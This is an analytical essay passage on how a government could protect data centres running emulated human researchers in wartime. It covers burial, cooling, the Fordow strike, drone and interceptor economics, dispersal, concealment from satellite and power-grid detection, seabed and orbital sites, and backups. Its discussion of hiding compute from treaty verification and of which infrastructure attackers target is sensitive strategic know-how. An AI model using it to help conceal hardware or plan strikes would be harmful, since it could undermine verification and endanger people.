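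Ilya Seredyuk, the governor of the Kuzbass coal region, has suggested putting a data centre of up to 16 storeys in a disused open-cast pit 100 to 300 metres deep, according to Век's *Глава Кузбасса предложил прятать дата-центры в угольные карьеры* (2026). A roof would cover the pit, with a park on top. The pit walls would stop anything that came from the side, but only the roof would protect the building against a missile from above, however deep the pit.

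President Putin has since ordered a plan for new data centres in Kuzbass and Yakutia by the end of the year (Trapnell 2026, *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans*). The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said data centres clearly "need to dig in".

### What burial costs

Estimates of the extra cost of building underground differ widely. According to ServerNews, Denis Patrikeev of iKS-Consulting told the newspaper *Vedomosti* that a buried data centre costs 30 to 40% more to build than a comparable one on the surface, because of the excavation, waterproofing and ventilation. Eldar Murtazin of Mobile Research Group put the cost of building in a former mine at two to five times normal, citing high building costs, groundwater and staffing problems, according to Trapnell. The estimates may differ partly because digging a new hall in a good place costs less than adapting an old mine in a bad one.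 Nobody has buried a data centre close to a gigawatt in size, so both figures are guesses at that scale.

The difference matters less for AI hardware than for ordinary servers, because chips make up most of the cost. Stargate UAE's first phase costs $30 billion. If a third of this pays for buildings, power and cooling, building underground would add $3 to 4 billion by Patrikeev's estimate, or 10 to 13% of the total. By Murtazin's highest estimate, it would add $40 billion, more than the price of the whole project. Protection above ground is cheaper. The Insider reports that the Russian measures could raise the prices data centres charge by up to 10%.

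Digging also takes time. Iran took about five years from starting work on its underground enrichment plant at Fordow to first enriching uranium there, though it was building in secret for part of that time. A government in a research race might care more about the delay than the money. At the recent rate of growth, the record for computing capacity at a single site would more than triple during a one-year delay.

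### The heat limit

The Russian ministry wants protective structures to keep the cooling and power working, not just the server halls. Doing this is much harder than keeping the computers intact. An underground data centre still needs electricity, communications, maintenance and a way to remove heat (Савенко, 2026, *Российские серверы предлагают увести под землю, чтобы не отдавать их зарубежным площадкам*).

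Since a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, a buried site that draws 100 MW, enough for three expensive minds or nearly 5,000 cheap ones, must move about 100 MW of heat to the surface for as long as it runs. If air or water carries the heat away, the flow it needs is

flow = heat / (heat capacity × temperature rise)

where the heat capacity is the energy that warms one cubic metre by one degree. Water's is about 3,500 times that of air, so water needs far smaller openings. In a cooling tower, evaporation removes most of the heat, and the water lost depends on how much energy it takes to turn water into vapour.

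| Method of removing 100 MW | Flow needed | Parts the enemy can hit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside air, warmed by 15°C | 5,500 cubic metres per second | intake shafts with about 550 square metres of opening, and as much again for exhaust |
| Evaporation in cooling towers | 42 litres of water per second | the towers and the water supply |
| Lake or sea water, warmed by 10°C | 2.4 cubic metres per second | an intake and an outlet pipe, each about a metre wide |

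Cooling with deep water offers by far the best protection, because the pumps can be underground and the ends of the pipes can lie on the bed of a lake or sea. A coal pit in Siberia would have no sea nearby. The mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which Reuters mentions as the UAE's alternative to flat desert, are near the coast, but the sea there is warm, so the pipes would have to carry more water.

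Old mines would provide natural cooling, as Seredyuk has argued, but only for a while, because rock conducts heat slowly. If a hall is kept 20°C warmer than the rock, each square metre of wall absorbs only about 5 watts after a year, so absorbing 100 MW would require some 20 square kilometres of tunnel wall. Siberian air would cool the halls very well for much of the year, but it would have to enter and leave through the shafts.

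A site could close its vents for a short time if it had a store of cold water to absorb its heat. A day's heat at 100 MW would warm about 100,000 cubic metres of water by 20°C, enough water to fill a cavern 20 metres wide, 20 metres high and 250 metres long. This might be a sensible precaution against a night of air raids, but no practical reservoir would be large enough to last through months of repairs. The site would also still need electricity, and generators cannot run with the vents closed because they need air and an outlet for exhaust.

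Burial still helps, because cooling towers and fans are much easier to replace than chips. The owner can keep spares on site and build twice as many coolers as it needs, spaced well apart, so that the enemy has to destroy more than half of them before any emulation stops.

A team of 1,000 emulated engineers running at five times human speed does 5,000 engineer-years of work a year. If an attack destroys their chips and replacing them takes six months, the owner loses 2,500 engineer-years. If the chips are safe underground and the owner needs two weeks to restore the cooling, the loss is about 190 engineer-years. But if the enemy attacked the cooling again every month, and each repair took two weeks, the team would lose almost half its work even if all the chips survived.

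Saved states are easier to protect than running minds. A storage drive that is switched off produces no heat, so the owner can put it in a sealed vault with no cooling shafts or pipes.

### What depth bought at Fordow

Iran's Fordow enrichment plant is the best test of deep burial so far. Its centrifuges stood in halls under a mountain near Qom, with 80 to 90 metres of rock above them by most estimates. When Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, it had no bomb that could reach them. On 22 June, American B-2 bombers dropped twelve GBU-57 bombs on the site, each weighing about 13.6 tonnes. A GBU-57 is usually said to penetrate up to 60 metres, and less in hard rock.

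The bombers therefore aimed at the ventilation shafts. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said a few days later that they had dropped six bombs on each of two shafts. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete shortly before the attack. The first bomb at each shaft removed the cover, the next four were meant to travel down the shaft and explode inside the plant, and the sixth was a spare.

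Accounts of the damage differed widely:

- President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites.
- An early report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months.
- CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities.
- In early July, the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years.
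- Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working, but also that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

Grossi's two statements are compatible, because a country can lose one plant and start again elsewhere. Some of the other disagreement probably arises because some claims are about delay to the whole programme and others are about damage to the halls at Fordow. The agency's inspectors had still not been inside Fordow by the end of 2025. The plant was probably out of use for a long time, if only because centrifuges spin so fast that a strong shock can wreck them.

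Chips have no moving parts and would survive a shock better than an enrichment plant's centrifuges, although pipes and cable connections might not. But a data centre would be easier to attack through its ventilation openings. An enrichment plant of Fordow's size probably uses no more than a few megawatts, so it needs little ventilation. An air-cooled site drawing 100 MW would need far larger openings, and bombs that only blocked them would stop the emulations.

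Depth did reduce the number of possible attackers to one, but that may not last. South Korea has built a ballistic missile with a bunker-busting warhead of about eight tonnes, and other countries could do the same if their rivals moved valuable things underground. The underground cloud site that Oracle announced in Israel in 2021 is 50 metres down, which should be more than enough to protect it from drones and most missiles but might not be enough against a GBU-57.

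### Cheap drones and costly interceptors

The Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones by June, according to the Gulf Cooperation Council's top official (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). The UAE's air defences alone had "dealt with" 414 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,914 drones by 29 March, according to the official count in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم (*الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم*, 2026).

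These are impressive numbers, but neither is an interception rate, because the Gulf total leaves out the weapons that got through and "dealt with" may include some misses. Even if the UAE had stopped 99% of 1,914 drones, about 19 would have reached their targets. If each drone has the same chance *p* of being shot down and an attacker sends *n* of them at one site, then

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − pⁿ

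If defences intercept 95% of drones, an attacker who sends 60 has a 95% chance of at least one hit. If they intercept 99%, the attacker needs about 300 drones for the same chance. Analysts usually price a Shahed-type drone at $20,000 to $50,000, so 300 of them cost around $10 million, compared with about $15 billion a year to rent the chips for 44 expensive minds.

The defender may have to spend far more than the attacker. A modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, roughly a hundred times as much as the drone. Firing one at each of 300 drones would cost $1.2 billion, or about a month's rent for those chips. An owner that rich might well pay it, since it could lose six months of work if it lost the site. It would make no sense to spend that much defending a thousand cheap emulations, whose chips rent for about $260 million a year.

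The supply of interceptors limits defenders more than money does. Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025. Firing two at every missile in the UAE's count would have used more than 850 in a month. Defenders therefore try to save them for missiles and to stop drones with guns, jammers and small interceptor drones, which Ukraine makes for a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor drone costs $5,000 and half miss, shooting down each attacking drone costs $10,000 on average, which is less than the attacker paid for it. Jamming is cheaper, but it doesn't work on drones that navigate by camera or are controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

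Intercontinental missiles are much harder to stop. Splitting Infinity puts the success rate of the American interceptors built for them at about 50% and their price at nearly $100 million each. A defender would have to fire seven interceptors, costing almost $700 million, to have a 99% chance of stopping one missile, assuming that one interceptor's failure does not make the next more likely to fail.

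### Attackers that hardening stops and attackers it delays

Hardening comes close to stopping an armed group or a small state with a few dozen drones. Such an attacker would have little chance of destroying chips under thick concrete or rock. With luck it might damage some coolers, but spares would limit the interruption.

A regional power with hundreds of missiles can keep firing until the interceptors run out. If the chips are underground, it still cannot easily destroy them, but it can repeatedly strike the coolers, transformers and entrances. How much research it prevents depends on whether it can damage these faster than the owner's crews can repair them.

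Hardening only delays a state that has heavy penetrating bombs or nuclear weapons. Such a state can disable a data centre without reaching its halls, because a site whose roads and shafts are blocked by rubble soon runs short of parts, fuel and staff. Israel bombed the access roads to Fordow the day after the American raid there.

Hackers and insiders can attack an underground data centre without getting through the rock around it. In the German town of Traben-Trarbach, criminals ran a data centre from a former NATO bunker designed with the Soviet army in mind, until police raided it in 2019.

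Delaying an attack can greatly help an owner whose emulated researchers run faster than humans. According to Caine, American officers had studied Fordow for fifteen years before the attack. The United States now has bombs designed for buried sites, so it would not need fifteen years to prepare for the next one. But a rival without such bombs would have to develop them. If that took five years, a workforce running at five times human speed would do twenty-five years of research in the meantime.

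## Dispersing and hiding the hardware

A government that disperses its hardware across three hundred known data centres expects to lose some, and hopes the enemy will run out of missiles or time before destroying most of them. It can count its remaining sites after every attack. A government that instead hides all its hardware in one secret data centre can never be sure that the site is still secret, and although it loses nothing until the enemy finds the site, it may then lose everything in one night.

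### Five hits on many sites

If an owner spreads the work evenly over *n* sites and an attacker destroys *k* of them, then

surviving share = 1 − k/n

Five successful attacks would destroy a workforce housed at five sites, but would leave 78% of a workforce spread evenly over 23 sites and 98.5% of one spread evenly over 334.

The formula assumes that the enemy has to hit each site separately, which is often untrue. Suppose 334 sites get their electricity through 20 large substations. Destroying five substations would cut off a quarter of the workforce, while destroying five data centres would cut off 1.5%. Backup generators would cover the first few days, but the owner would then have to supply about eighty sites with diesel.

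Cutting the network links would do less harm, because each emulation could keep thinking in its own building. Colleagues in different buildings could no longer talk, but they could still exchange drafts on storage drives carried by car.

Even sites that are far apart can all fail together if they install the same faulty or sabotaged software update on the same day. The owner can reduce this risk by updating a few sites first and waiting a week or two before updating the rest. All the sites also depend on the same few factories for replacement chips and transformers.

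### A thousand researchers in scattered buildings

In the high case, where each mind needs 28 megawatts, a 100-megawatt site holds three minds and a team of 1,000 needs 334 sites. This is almost four times the 86 sites that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered in autumn 2026, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The owner could disperse the team further by giving each mind its own site, but could not easily use sites too small to hold a whole mind, because a mind stops if part of its hardware stops.

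Dispersal would slow an attacker greatly. In October 2026 Ukraine hit five Russian data centres in eleven days. At that pace an attacker could hit 23 sites in about seven weeks but would need two years to hit 334, and the owner could repair the first sites hit in the meantime.

But dispersal also spreads out the defences. Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, which is fewer than two for each of the 334 sites. A government could defend a few sites well, but it could hardly defend many. Having many sites is probably still better against an enemy with a few dozen good missiles. Against an enemy with thousands of cheap drones, every site would need at least guns and nets.

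In the low case, one mind needs two servers and 21 kilowatts, about as much power as 15 to 20 American homes use. An ordinary office building can supply that, and a rooftop air conditioner can remove the heat. The owner could put each of 1,000 minds in a separate building, and an enemy would have to find and destroy 500 buildings to stop half the work.

However, dispersal would make theft, Hanson's main security worry about emulations, easier. Thieves would have more sites to break into, and a burglar could carry two servers out of an office building. Splitting Infinity recommends distributed computation as a protection for digital minds. Its extreme version is encrypted multiparty computation, in which several computers run a program together without any of their owners learning what it contains. A government could then run emulations on machines it did not trust. But present methods make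 programs enormously slower and require the computers to exchange messages constantly, so the emulations would lose their speed advantage.

### The price in speed

Emulations running at five times human speed can still talk to colleagues across a continent, so spreading them out costs the owner money but hardly slows the research.

A team running at 1,000 times human speed has to stay within about 20 km of each other to talk normally. Each mind could run in a different building in the same city, which would protect most of the team from a single missile. But the buildings would probably share an electricity supply, and one large nuclear weapon could destroy most of them.

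If the owner puts those minds in different provinces, they have to work separately or slow down. A project that needs ten years of continuous discussion takes less than four days at 1,000x but two years at 5x, so dispersing its team across a continent gives up nearly all the speed for which the government built the team.

### Joining distant data centres for AI training

Few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity, which gives AI companies their own reason to link distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American power plants linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre.

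Training adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers that make up an AI model. Each site would hold a copy of the model, process its share of a batch of text for about five seconds, and then exchange its proposed adjustments with the other sites. Light would take 24 milliseconds to travel through the whole network, but there are so many adjustments that sending them would take about 220 milliseconds, even over very large cables. The exchange would slow training by at most 5%, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. Nvidia has already trained a model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

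Other methods need even less communication. In DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps between exchanges. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated this over 1,000 km of fibre and found that the sites could round each number to 5 bits instead of 16 and miss about 2% of the exchanges with little harm. The simulated model had only 22,000 parameters, so these figures may not hold for a large one.

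Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a training method in which no group of chips waits for the others. In its simulation, 2.4 million chips each failed about once a year, which amounts to roughly 270 failures an hour. When all the chips worked as one group, they spent only 40% of their time on useful training, even though the system could drop broken chips and continue. Dividing them into sixteen groups raised this to 86%, because each failure interrupted only one group.

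These methods would not help to split a single mind between sites. Its computers must exchange signals every 0.1 to 1 milliseconds of brain time, so even at human speed they would communicate 5,000 to 50,000 times as often as the sites in Epoch AI's example. Training also tolerates errors because it averages many rough adjustments. Real synapses often fail to pass on a signal, so an emulation might also cope with losing a few scattered signals. But it could hardly cope if half its brain fell silent for 2% of the time, which is nearly half an hour a day.

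Dispersing a team of minds is easier than dispersing a training run. Colleagues exchange words and files, which need far less network capacity than the trillions of parameter adjustments exchanged in training, and if one mind stops, the others can carry on. DeepMind's sixteen groups are a fair model for sixteen sites whose emulated researchers can work for hours without hearing from the other sites.

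A government in a hurry would probably start with data centres that AI companies had already built. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses of up to about a gigawatt, because each long link adds a point of failure and each new region requires its own permits. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects power shortages to push companies towards more distributed training, perhaps over the large amount of unused fibre already in the ground. If that happens, the government might inherit a network that is already dispersed.

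### Germany's scattered aircraft factories

The best historical test of dispersal is German aircraft production in the Second World War. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) studied it using captured records, visits to factories and interviews with the people who had run them.

After heavy raids in February 1944, Germany ordered its whole aircraft industry to disperse. It planned to divide 27 main plants among 729 small ones, about 300 of which were in use when the war ended. Between July 1943 and December 1944 Germany built 53,000 aircraft. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that bombing had prevented another 18,000, about a quarter of what Germany could have built.

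About half of that loss came from damage to factories and half from the dispersal itself. Factories stopped work while they moved. Junkers lost three months when it moved engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen. The scattered plants also needed more managers than Germany had. One German official estimated that they needed 20% more workers in supporting jobs such as transport and inspection.

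Even so, the survey concluded that Germany would probably have lost as many aircraft without dispersal, or more. That conclusion is counterfactual, and elsewhere in the same report the survey suggests that dispersal may have lost Germany more aircraft than direct bombing did. It seems safe to say that dispersal kept the factories running, though with heavy losses of production. It is much less certain that it increased the number of aircraft Germany built.

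The dispersed industry eventually failed because it depended on railways. Wings, engines and fuselages now came from towns hundreds of kilometres apart. When the Allies wrecked the transport system in late 1944, the small plants could no longer get parts to the assembly lines, although many of the plants were undamaged.

Emulated researchers would be less exposed to this, since their products are files. Their equivalent of the railways is the electricity supply, which they need every second. Early in the war, most German aircraft factories worked only one shift a day, so if bombs destroyed half of them, the rest could in theory make up the loss by working two. Chips that run emulations would have no such spare capacity, because they would already be working day and night.

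An owner of emulations could avoid some of Germany's problems by dispersing from the start. In 1942 German planners finished a study of how to disperse the industry, but the high command disliked such a defensive plan and industrialists thought it inefficient. Two years later the industry had to disperse under attack. A government that fills one enormous campus first, because it is cheaper, could repeat the mistake.

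Dispersal also confused the Allies. They expected Germany to build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, and it built 39,807. The most successful sites were small wooden factories in forests, with green roofs under the treetops. Allied pilots destroyed many jets parked along a nearby motorway, but they never learned exactly where any of the forest factories were. One forest factory, at Gauting, took two months to build. An underground plant at Kematen was still unfinished after ten months and cost about thirteen times as much per square foot of working space. But workers in the forest lost 50 hours a month to air raids, while those underground lost none.

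### What gives a hidden data centre away

Trees would not hide a modern data centre of any size, because it has to release waste heat that an enemy could detect. Most research on finding undeclared data centres comes from people who want to enforce treaties on AI, but an enemy choosing targets would look for the same signs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed the methods and found that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts.

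| H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment visible from above | Expensive minds | Cheap minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | cooling towers or large chillers, rare on so small a building | half of one | about 660 |
| 1,000 | chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | none | 66 |
| 100 | ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | none | 6 |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from one program that detects data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, but even the smallest expensive mind needs nearly three times that much power, and spy agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites than the program can. The mind's owner should therefore assume that an enemy with satellites will see the building.

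The enemy may not know which data centres run emulations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre runs AI or something else, and the same would be true of emulations. An owner could mix its sites with ordinary data centres, so that the enemy would have to bomb many of the wrong ones or find an informant.

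Heat can show whether a site is working. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes how the company SatVu photographed the heat from a Bitcoin-mining centre in Texas in enough detail to show features 3.5 metres across. Unlike most buildings, a data centre may also stay at nearly the same temperature all day, because its chips never stop.

The electricity supply could also reveal where the hardware is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that even public satellite images show the power lines to large industrial sites. An enemy who hacked a utility's records could also look for customers whose demand never falls at night. This search would find an emulation that uses a lot of power, but it would also turn up smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. It would be almost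 useless for finding an emulation that uses little enough power to run in an office block.

Chip purchases are harder to hide than buildings if the owner needs many chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think about a million might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. That would be enough for only 50 emulations if each needed 20,000 chips. If each needed only 15, a team of 1,000 would use 15,000 chips, or 1.5% of that million. However, purchase records show who owns the chips but not where they are, which an attacker would need to know to bomb them.

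Public researchers are getting better at finding sites. Epoch AI's map covered 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025 and grew to cover 44% in less than a year, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using building permits to learn what satellite images do not show, but a secret military project would not publish its permits. It would still employ builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might talk.

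Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined government might, with difficulty, hide as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents. That hardware would run only five emulated researchers in the high case, which is too few to win an arms race, but more than 6,000 in the low case. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that AI companies could not keep large data centres secret even if they spread their training over many of them. That conclusion should hold for emulations that need a lot of compute, but probably not for those that need little.

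### Putting the hardware on allied soil

A government can also move its hardware beyond the enemy's reach. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, measured by investment. An American emulation project would therefore have many American-run sites abroad to choose from. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* explains that companies may build abroad anyway if they cannot get enough electricity or grid connections at home.

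Sites in different countries rarely share a power grid, and an enemy that bombs one may bring another country into the war. But distance from the enemy matters more than the number of countries. Iranian drones reached American-owned data centres in the UAE, which is close to Iran. A host government could also enter the building, cut the power or demand a share of the research. A cautious owner would send abroad only copies of researchers it was willing to lose.

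### Ships and the seabed

A data centre on a ship could move, unlike one on land. A large cruise ship generates 60 to 100 megawatts, enough for two or three minds that each need about 30 megawatts, if the ship itself uses little power. Each mind would require tens of thousands of gallons of fuel a day, so tankers would have to visit often. Radar satellites can also follow large ships across the open sea, and one torpedo could sink the ship with the minds and any saved states on board.

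A submarine would be much easier to hide. Its reactor could easily supply the 2 megawatts or so that a hundred low-power emulations would need in total, and seawater would cool their hardware. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so the emulations could send back their results only when the submarine came near the surface or raised an antenna.

Companies have put data centres on the seabed too. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) describe a Microsoft capsule that spent two years off Orkney with 864 servers. The servers failed at about an eighth of the usual rate, probably because the capsule contained dry nitrogen and there were no people inside to bump into the equipment. A Chinese company operates capsules 35 metres underwater off the island of Hainan.

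At that depth, a satellite would probably not detect the heat of even a 200-megawatt cluster in open water with a normal current. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 km away, though ships and wind farms make similar sounds. An enemy would have the best chance of finding the cluster during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables and most broadcast their positions.

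Repairs are the main problem with undersea capsules. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, the 20,000 chips of an expensive mind would have a fault about every two and a half hours. Technicians on land can replace a cable or a chip, but a crew at sea has to raise the whole capsule. The owner could install many spares, but that would be very expensive. A cheap mind on 15 chips would have a fault only about every five months, so a capsule full of cheap minds could run for a long time without a visit.

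Teague and colleagues conclude that an old mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be a better hiding place than the seabed. A seabed site would also be easy to sabotage. In 2022 somebody blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea, and investigators struggled to identify the culprits.

### Orbital data centres

On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite to test AI chips in space (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). It carries four chips of a type that Google already uses on the ground (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). Google wants to know how well the chips withstand radiation, extreme temperatures and the stress of a launch. The experiments will last a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI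 infrastructure*).

If each of these chips can do the work of one H100, a mind that takes a lot of computing to run would need 5,000 such satellites, all within a few kilometres of each other. It would also need about 75,000 square metres of solar panels, roughly ten football pitches, and large radiators to get rid of the heat. A mind that takes little computing needs only 21 kilowatts, about as much as a large communications satellite. A country that can launch thousands of communications satellites could probably launch a thousand of these smaller minds, once it knew the chips would survive.

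Hardware on satellites would be out of reach of drones and ordinary missiles, and in the right orbit it would have almost continuous sunlight for power. But its owner could not hide it, because anyone with a good radar can calculate a satellite's path. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites of their own with missiles. An enemy could also jam the radio links, hack the control system or bomb the ground stations that receive the results.

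Shooting down a thousand satellites one at a time would be slow and expensive, and the debris would threaten the attacker's own satellites. A nuclear explosion in space could disable many at once. The American test that put out street lights in Hawaii in 1962 also filled nearby orbits with radiation, which ruined several satellites over the following months. Spreading the minds over more satellites would give little protection if all the satellites passed through the same radiation. Technicians also couldn't go up to replace the damaged chips.

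## What backups save and what they do not

Hardening, dispersal and secrecy are meant to keep the machines running. If the machines stop anyway, a backup (a saved state stored in another building) can preserve an emulated engineer's mind, and copies of her files can preserve her finished work. But she cannot run again without chips, power and cooling, which may take months to replace.

### How much life is lost since the last save

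How much an emulation forgets when it restarts from a backup depends on its speed:

subjective time lost = speedup × time since the last save

If the owner saves once a day, an engineer running at 5x loses up to five subjective days. At 1,000x she loses up to 1,000 days, or two years and nine months. The table shows how often the owner must save to keep the loss below one subjective day, and how fast each mind's network link would have to be to send a full copy that often.

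| Speedup | Most time lost with a daily save | Save interval that limits the loss to one subjective day | Link needed per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1 day | 24 hours | 0.4 terabits per second |
| 5x | 5 days | 4.8 hours | 1.9 terabits per second |
| 100x | 100 days | 14 minutes | 37 terabits per second |
| 1,000x | 1,000 days | 86 seconds | 370 terabits per second |

The last column assumes a file of 4 petabytes, the midpoint of the 3 to 5 petabytes that *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* estimates for one mind. The largest undersea cables carry a few hundred terabits per second, so sending full copies of one very fast mind could take up a whole cable's capacity. Even writing the file to drives in the same building takes about 80 seconds on current hardware, which would leave a mind running at 1,000x almost no time to think between saves.

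Finished work is much easier to protect. A year of an engineer's drawings and calculations might fill a terabyte, which a link carrying 1 terabit per second can send in eight seconds. The owner can send each file to another site as soon as the engineer finishes it, so the design of a part may survive an attack that erases her memory of designing it.

### Getting the file out of the building

Sending 4 petabytes over a 1-terabit link takes about nine hours:

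4 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits per byte / 10¹² bits per second = 32,000 seconds

If 1,000 minds take turns on that link, the transfer takes a little over a year, and by the end the oldest file is five subjective years out of date for an engineer running at 5x. The high case is easier because it assumes the owner has halved each file by deleting weak synapses. With 23 sites, each with its own 1-terabit link, all the minds could then be transferred in about eight days.

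After the first full copy, the owner needs to send only what has changed. If that is 1% of the file, an update takes five minutes per mind, or just under four days for 1,000 minds sharing one link. Nobody knows the true percentage. According to the same essay, the methods that can show individual synapses throughout a brain destroy it, so researchers cannot watch a whole brain's synapses change from one day to the next.

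Backups take even less space when the workers are copies of the same person, because the copies start from the same scan. Suppose the 1,000 engineers are copies of ten people, and each differs from the original by 5%. The owner can store ten full files and 1,000 sets of differences, which take 240 petabytes instead of 4,000. The saving shrinks as the copies learn different things. It would be small for unrelated people, because their brains differ mostly in their wiring, which takes up most of the file. An owner who starts a fresh copy for every short task, as Shulman proposed, needs to back up only the original and the results.

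Another method is to record everything an emulation sees and hears after a save. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, the owner can restart her from the old file, replay the recording and get back exactly the mind that the attack destroyed. The recording is tiny compared with a brain file. But replaying five subjective days at 5x speed takes a full day on the same scarce chips, so this method restores her memories but doesn't make up the lost time.

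Sending drives by lorry may be faster than using any of these links. In 2025, manufacturers announced solid-state drives that hold about 245 terabytes. Seventeen of them can hold one mind and would fit in a suitcase, and one lorry could carry the drives for all 1,000 minds. A ten-hour journey would deliver data at almost 900 terabits per second, not counting the time needed to fill the drives.

### Ukraine's data abroad and Estonia's data embassy

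Governments have already moved data out of an enemy's reach. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law to allow state data to be stored in foreign-run clouds. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and by the end of the year Ukrainian ministries, universities and companies had moved more than 10 petabytes to Amazon's cloud. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved 4 petabytes and 270 applications in under 45 days.

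According to an Associated Press report on ABC News, data on servers in allied European countries still limited the damage from Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres in 2026, while Russia requires companies to keep all their data inside the country.

Under a 2017 agreement, made in peacetime, Estonia keeps copies of its most important registers, such as those of land and population, in a state-run data centre in Luxembourg. The servers have protections like an embassy's, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter the space that holds them without Estonia's permission. An emulation owner would want the same terms, since a host with access to the backups could copy the emulated researchers stored in them.

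These cases are good precedents for storing emulations abroad but poor ones for running them there. A foreign country could store a thousand emulated engineers safely for years without having the hardware to run ten of them. The 10 petabytes that left Ukraine would hold two and a half full-sized minds. PrivatBank had used about 3,500 servers in Ukraine, a modest load for a large cloud company, whereas one mind that needs a lot of computing power would take 2,500 servers full of AI chips.

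### Restarting means waiting for machines

Restarting an emulation from a backup requires free memory, and after an attack other emulations already fill the memory of the surviving chips. The owner can pause one emulated engineer to run another, or let them take turns, but neither increases the total amount of work done. The owner can still choose which emulations to pause. A government that loses a third of its machines can stop its least urgent projects first, so it may lose less than a third of the value of its research.

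How long the shortage lasts depends on what the attack destroyed. These are rough estimates for one large site:

| Loss | Replacement time | What the owner waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Grid or network connection | hours to weeks | repair crews |
| Cooling plant or transformers | weeks with spares, up to two and a half years without | specialised equipment |
| Most of the chips | six months to a year or more | factory output |
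| The whole site | one to three years | construction, power and chips |

Construction can go faster if a suitable building already exists. xAI installed the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus cluster in an empty factory in 122 days. Allowing six months to get the chips matches the forecast that The Insider cited for Yandex, though Yandex is buying in unusually difficult conditions. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), Russian AI companies were already struggling to get chips and electricity before the attacks.

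Even a country free to buy any chips would wait longer for a much larger order. The LessWrong essay uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI chips grows from 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later, so factories would produce at least 60 million in 2027. If an attack destroyed a third of the machines running a thousand minds that each need about 20,000 chips, the owner would have to replace 6.7 million chips, or six weeks of world output. If it could buy a tenth of that output, replacement would take 13 months. The team would lose a little under a fifth of a year's research, assuming the chips arrived steadily and were put to use at once. If each mind needed about 15 chips, the owner would have to replace 5,000, which is less than an hour of world output.

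These sums assume that the chip factories still work. TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory used with them. A chip spends about three months in the factory before packaging and testing. If a war stopped production in Taiwan, the owner might wait years for replacement chips while new factories were built. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took more than three years from the start of construction to volume production. An enemy could delay repairs to every damaged data centre by attacking a handful of factories in a third country, though it would also lose its own supply if it bought chips there.

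### What an idle reserve is worth

A reserve of idle machines can shorten the wait from months to the hours it takes to load the saved states, but it is an inefficient way to get more research done. Suppose a government has six equal sites and enough hardware for 1,200 minds. If it leaves a sixth of the hardware idle and then loses a site, all 1,000 of its researchers can keep working. If it runs all 1,200 and loses a site for six months, it still gets the equivalent of 1,100 researchers working for the whole year, 100 more than with the reserve.

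An empty reserve lets every project continue when the government loses a site, which matters if one of them must not stop. But the government can get most of that benefit by filling the reserve with extra researchers on work it can do without, and pausing them when it needs the capacity. Filling the reserve this way is a mistake only if the government comes to depend on those researchers' work.

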